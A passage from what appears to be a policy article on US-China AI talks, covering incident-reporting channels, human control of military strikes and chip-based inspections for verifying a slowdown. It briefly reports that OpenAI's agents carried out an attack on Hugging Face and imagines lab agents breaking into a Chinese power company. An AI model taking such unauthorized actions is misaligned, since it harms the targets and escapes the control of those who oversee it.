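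Ansari also notes that the main computation thresholds count only the operations used for training. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, so an open model below a legal threshold may become dangerous when someone with enough computing power runs it. None of the twenty methods was rated adequate against a highly capable government running its own models, which is a serious problem for any future treaty.

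### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said the talks were also meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control.

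Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader than a similar statement Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Details of the incident channel were still unsettled when the leaders met, and the dispute over chips continued. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

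An incident channel is probably the easiest of these promises to keep, because both governments benefit from knowing that an attack was an accident. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington can only share what it knows. OpenAI took more than a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and no federal law required it to tell the government. A law requiring companies to report such incidents would therefore make the channel more useful.

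A military promise that a human will approve every strike is much harder to check. An inspector could watch an officer approve every strike during a demonstration, and the army could switch to automatic approval the next day. Each side has to rely on the other keeping the promise out of fear that its own weapons will make a mistake.

An agreement to slow down would need a limit that both sides could measure, a way to detect violations, and a response that left the cheater no better off. Detection wouldn't have to be immediate. If both countries agreed to work at half speed and one secretly returned to full speed, it would gain half a month of progress for every month it went undetected. Reliable inspections every three months would limit that gain to about six weeks, which might not be worth the risk of restarting the race.

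Chips are the best thing to inspect because they are physical objects, and a large training run needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. A copy of a model, by contrast, fits on a few hard drives. Inspectors would have to confirm how many chips a data centre held and roughly what they were used for, without learning the model's design. They would also have to find data centres that a government had hidden, and account for research that lets developers do more with each chip.

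Some of the tools may come from export enforcement. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and the defence bill could extend such tracking. But tracking Nvidia's chips won't reveal how many chips China makes for itself. American inspectors would need the Chinese government's permission to count those, and it would surely ask for the same access to the data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic use.
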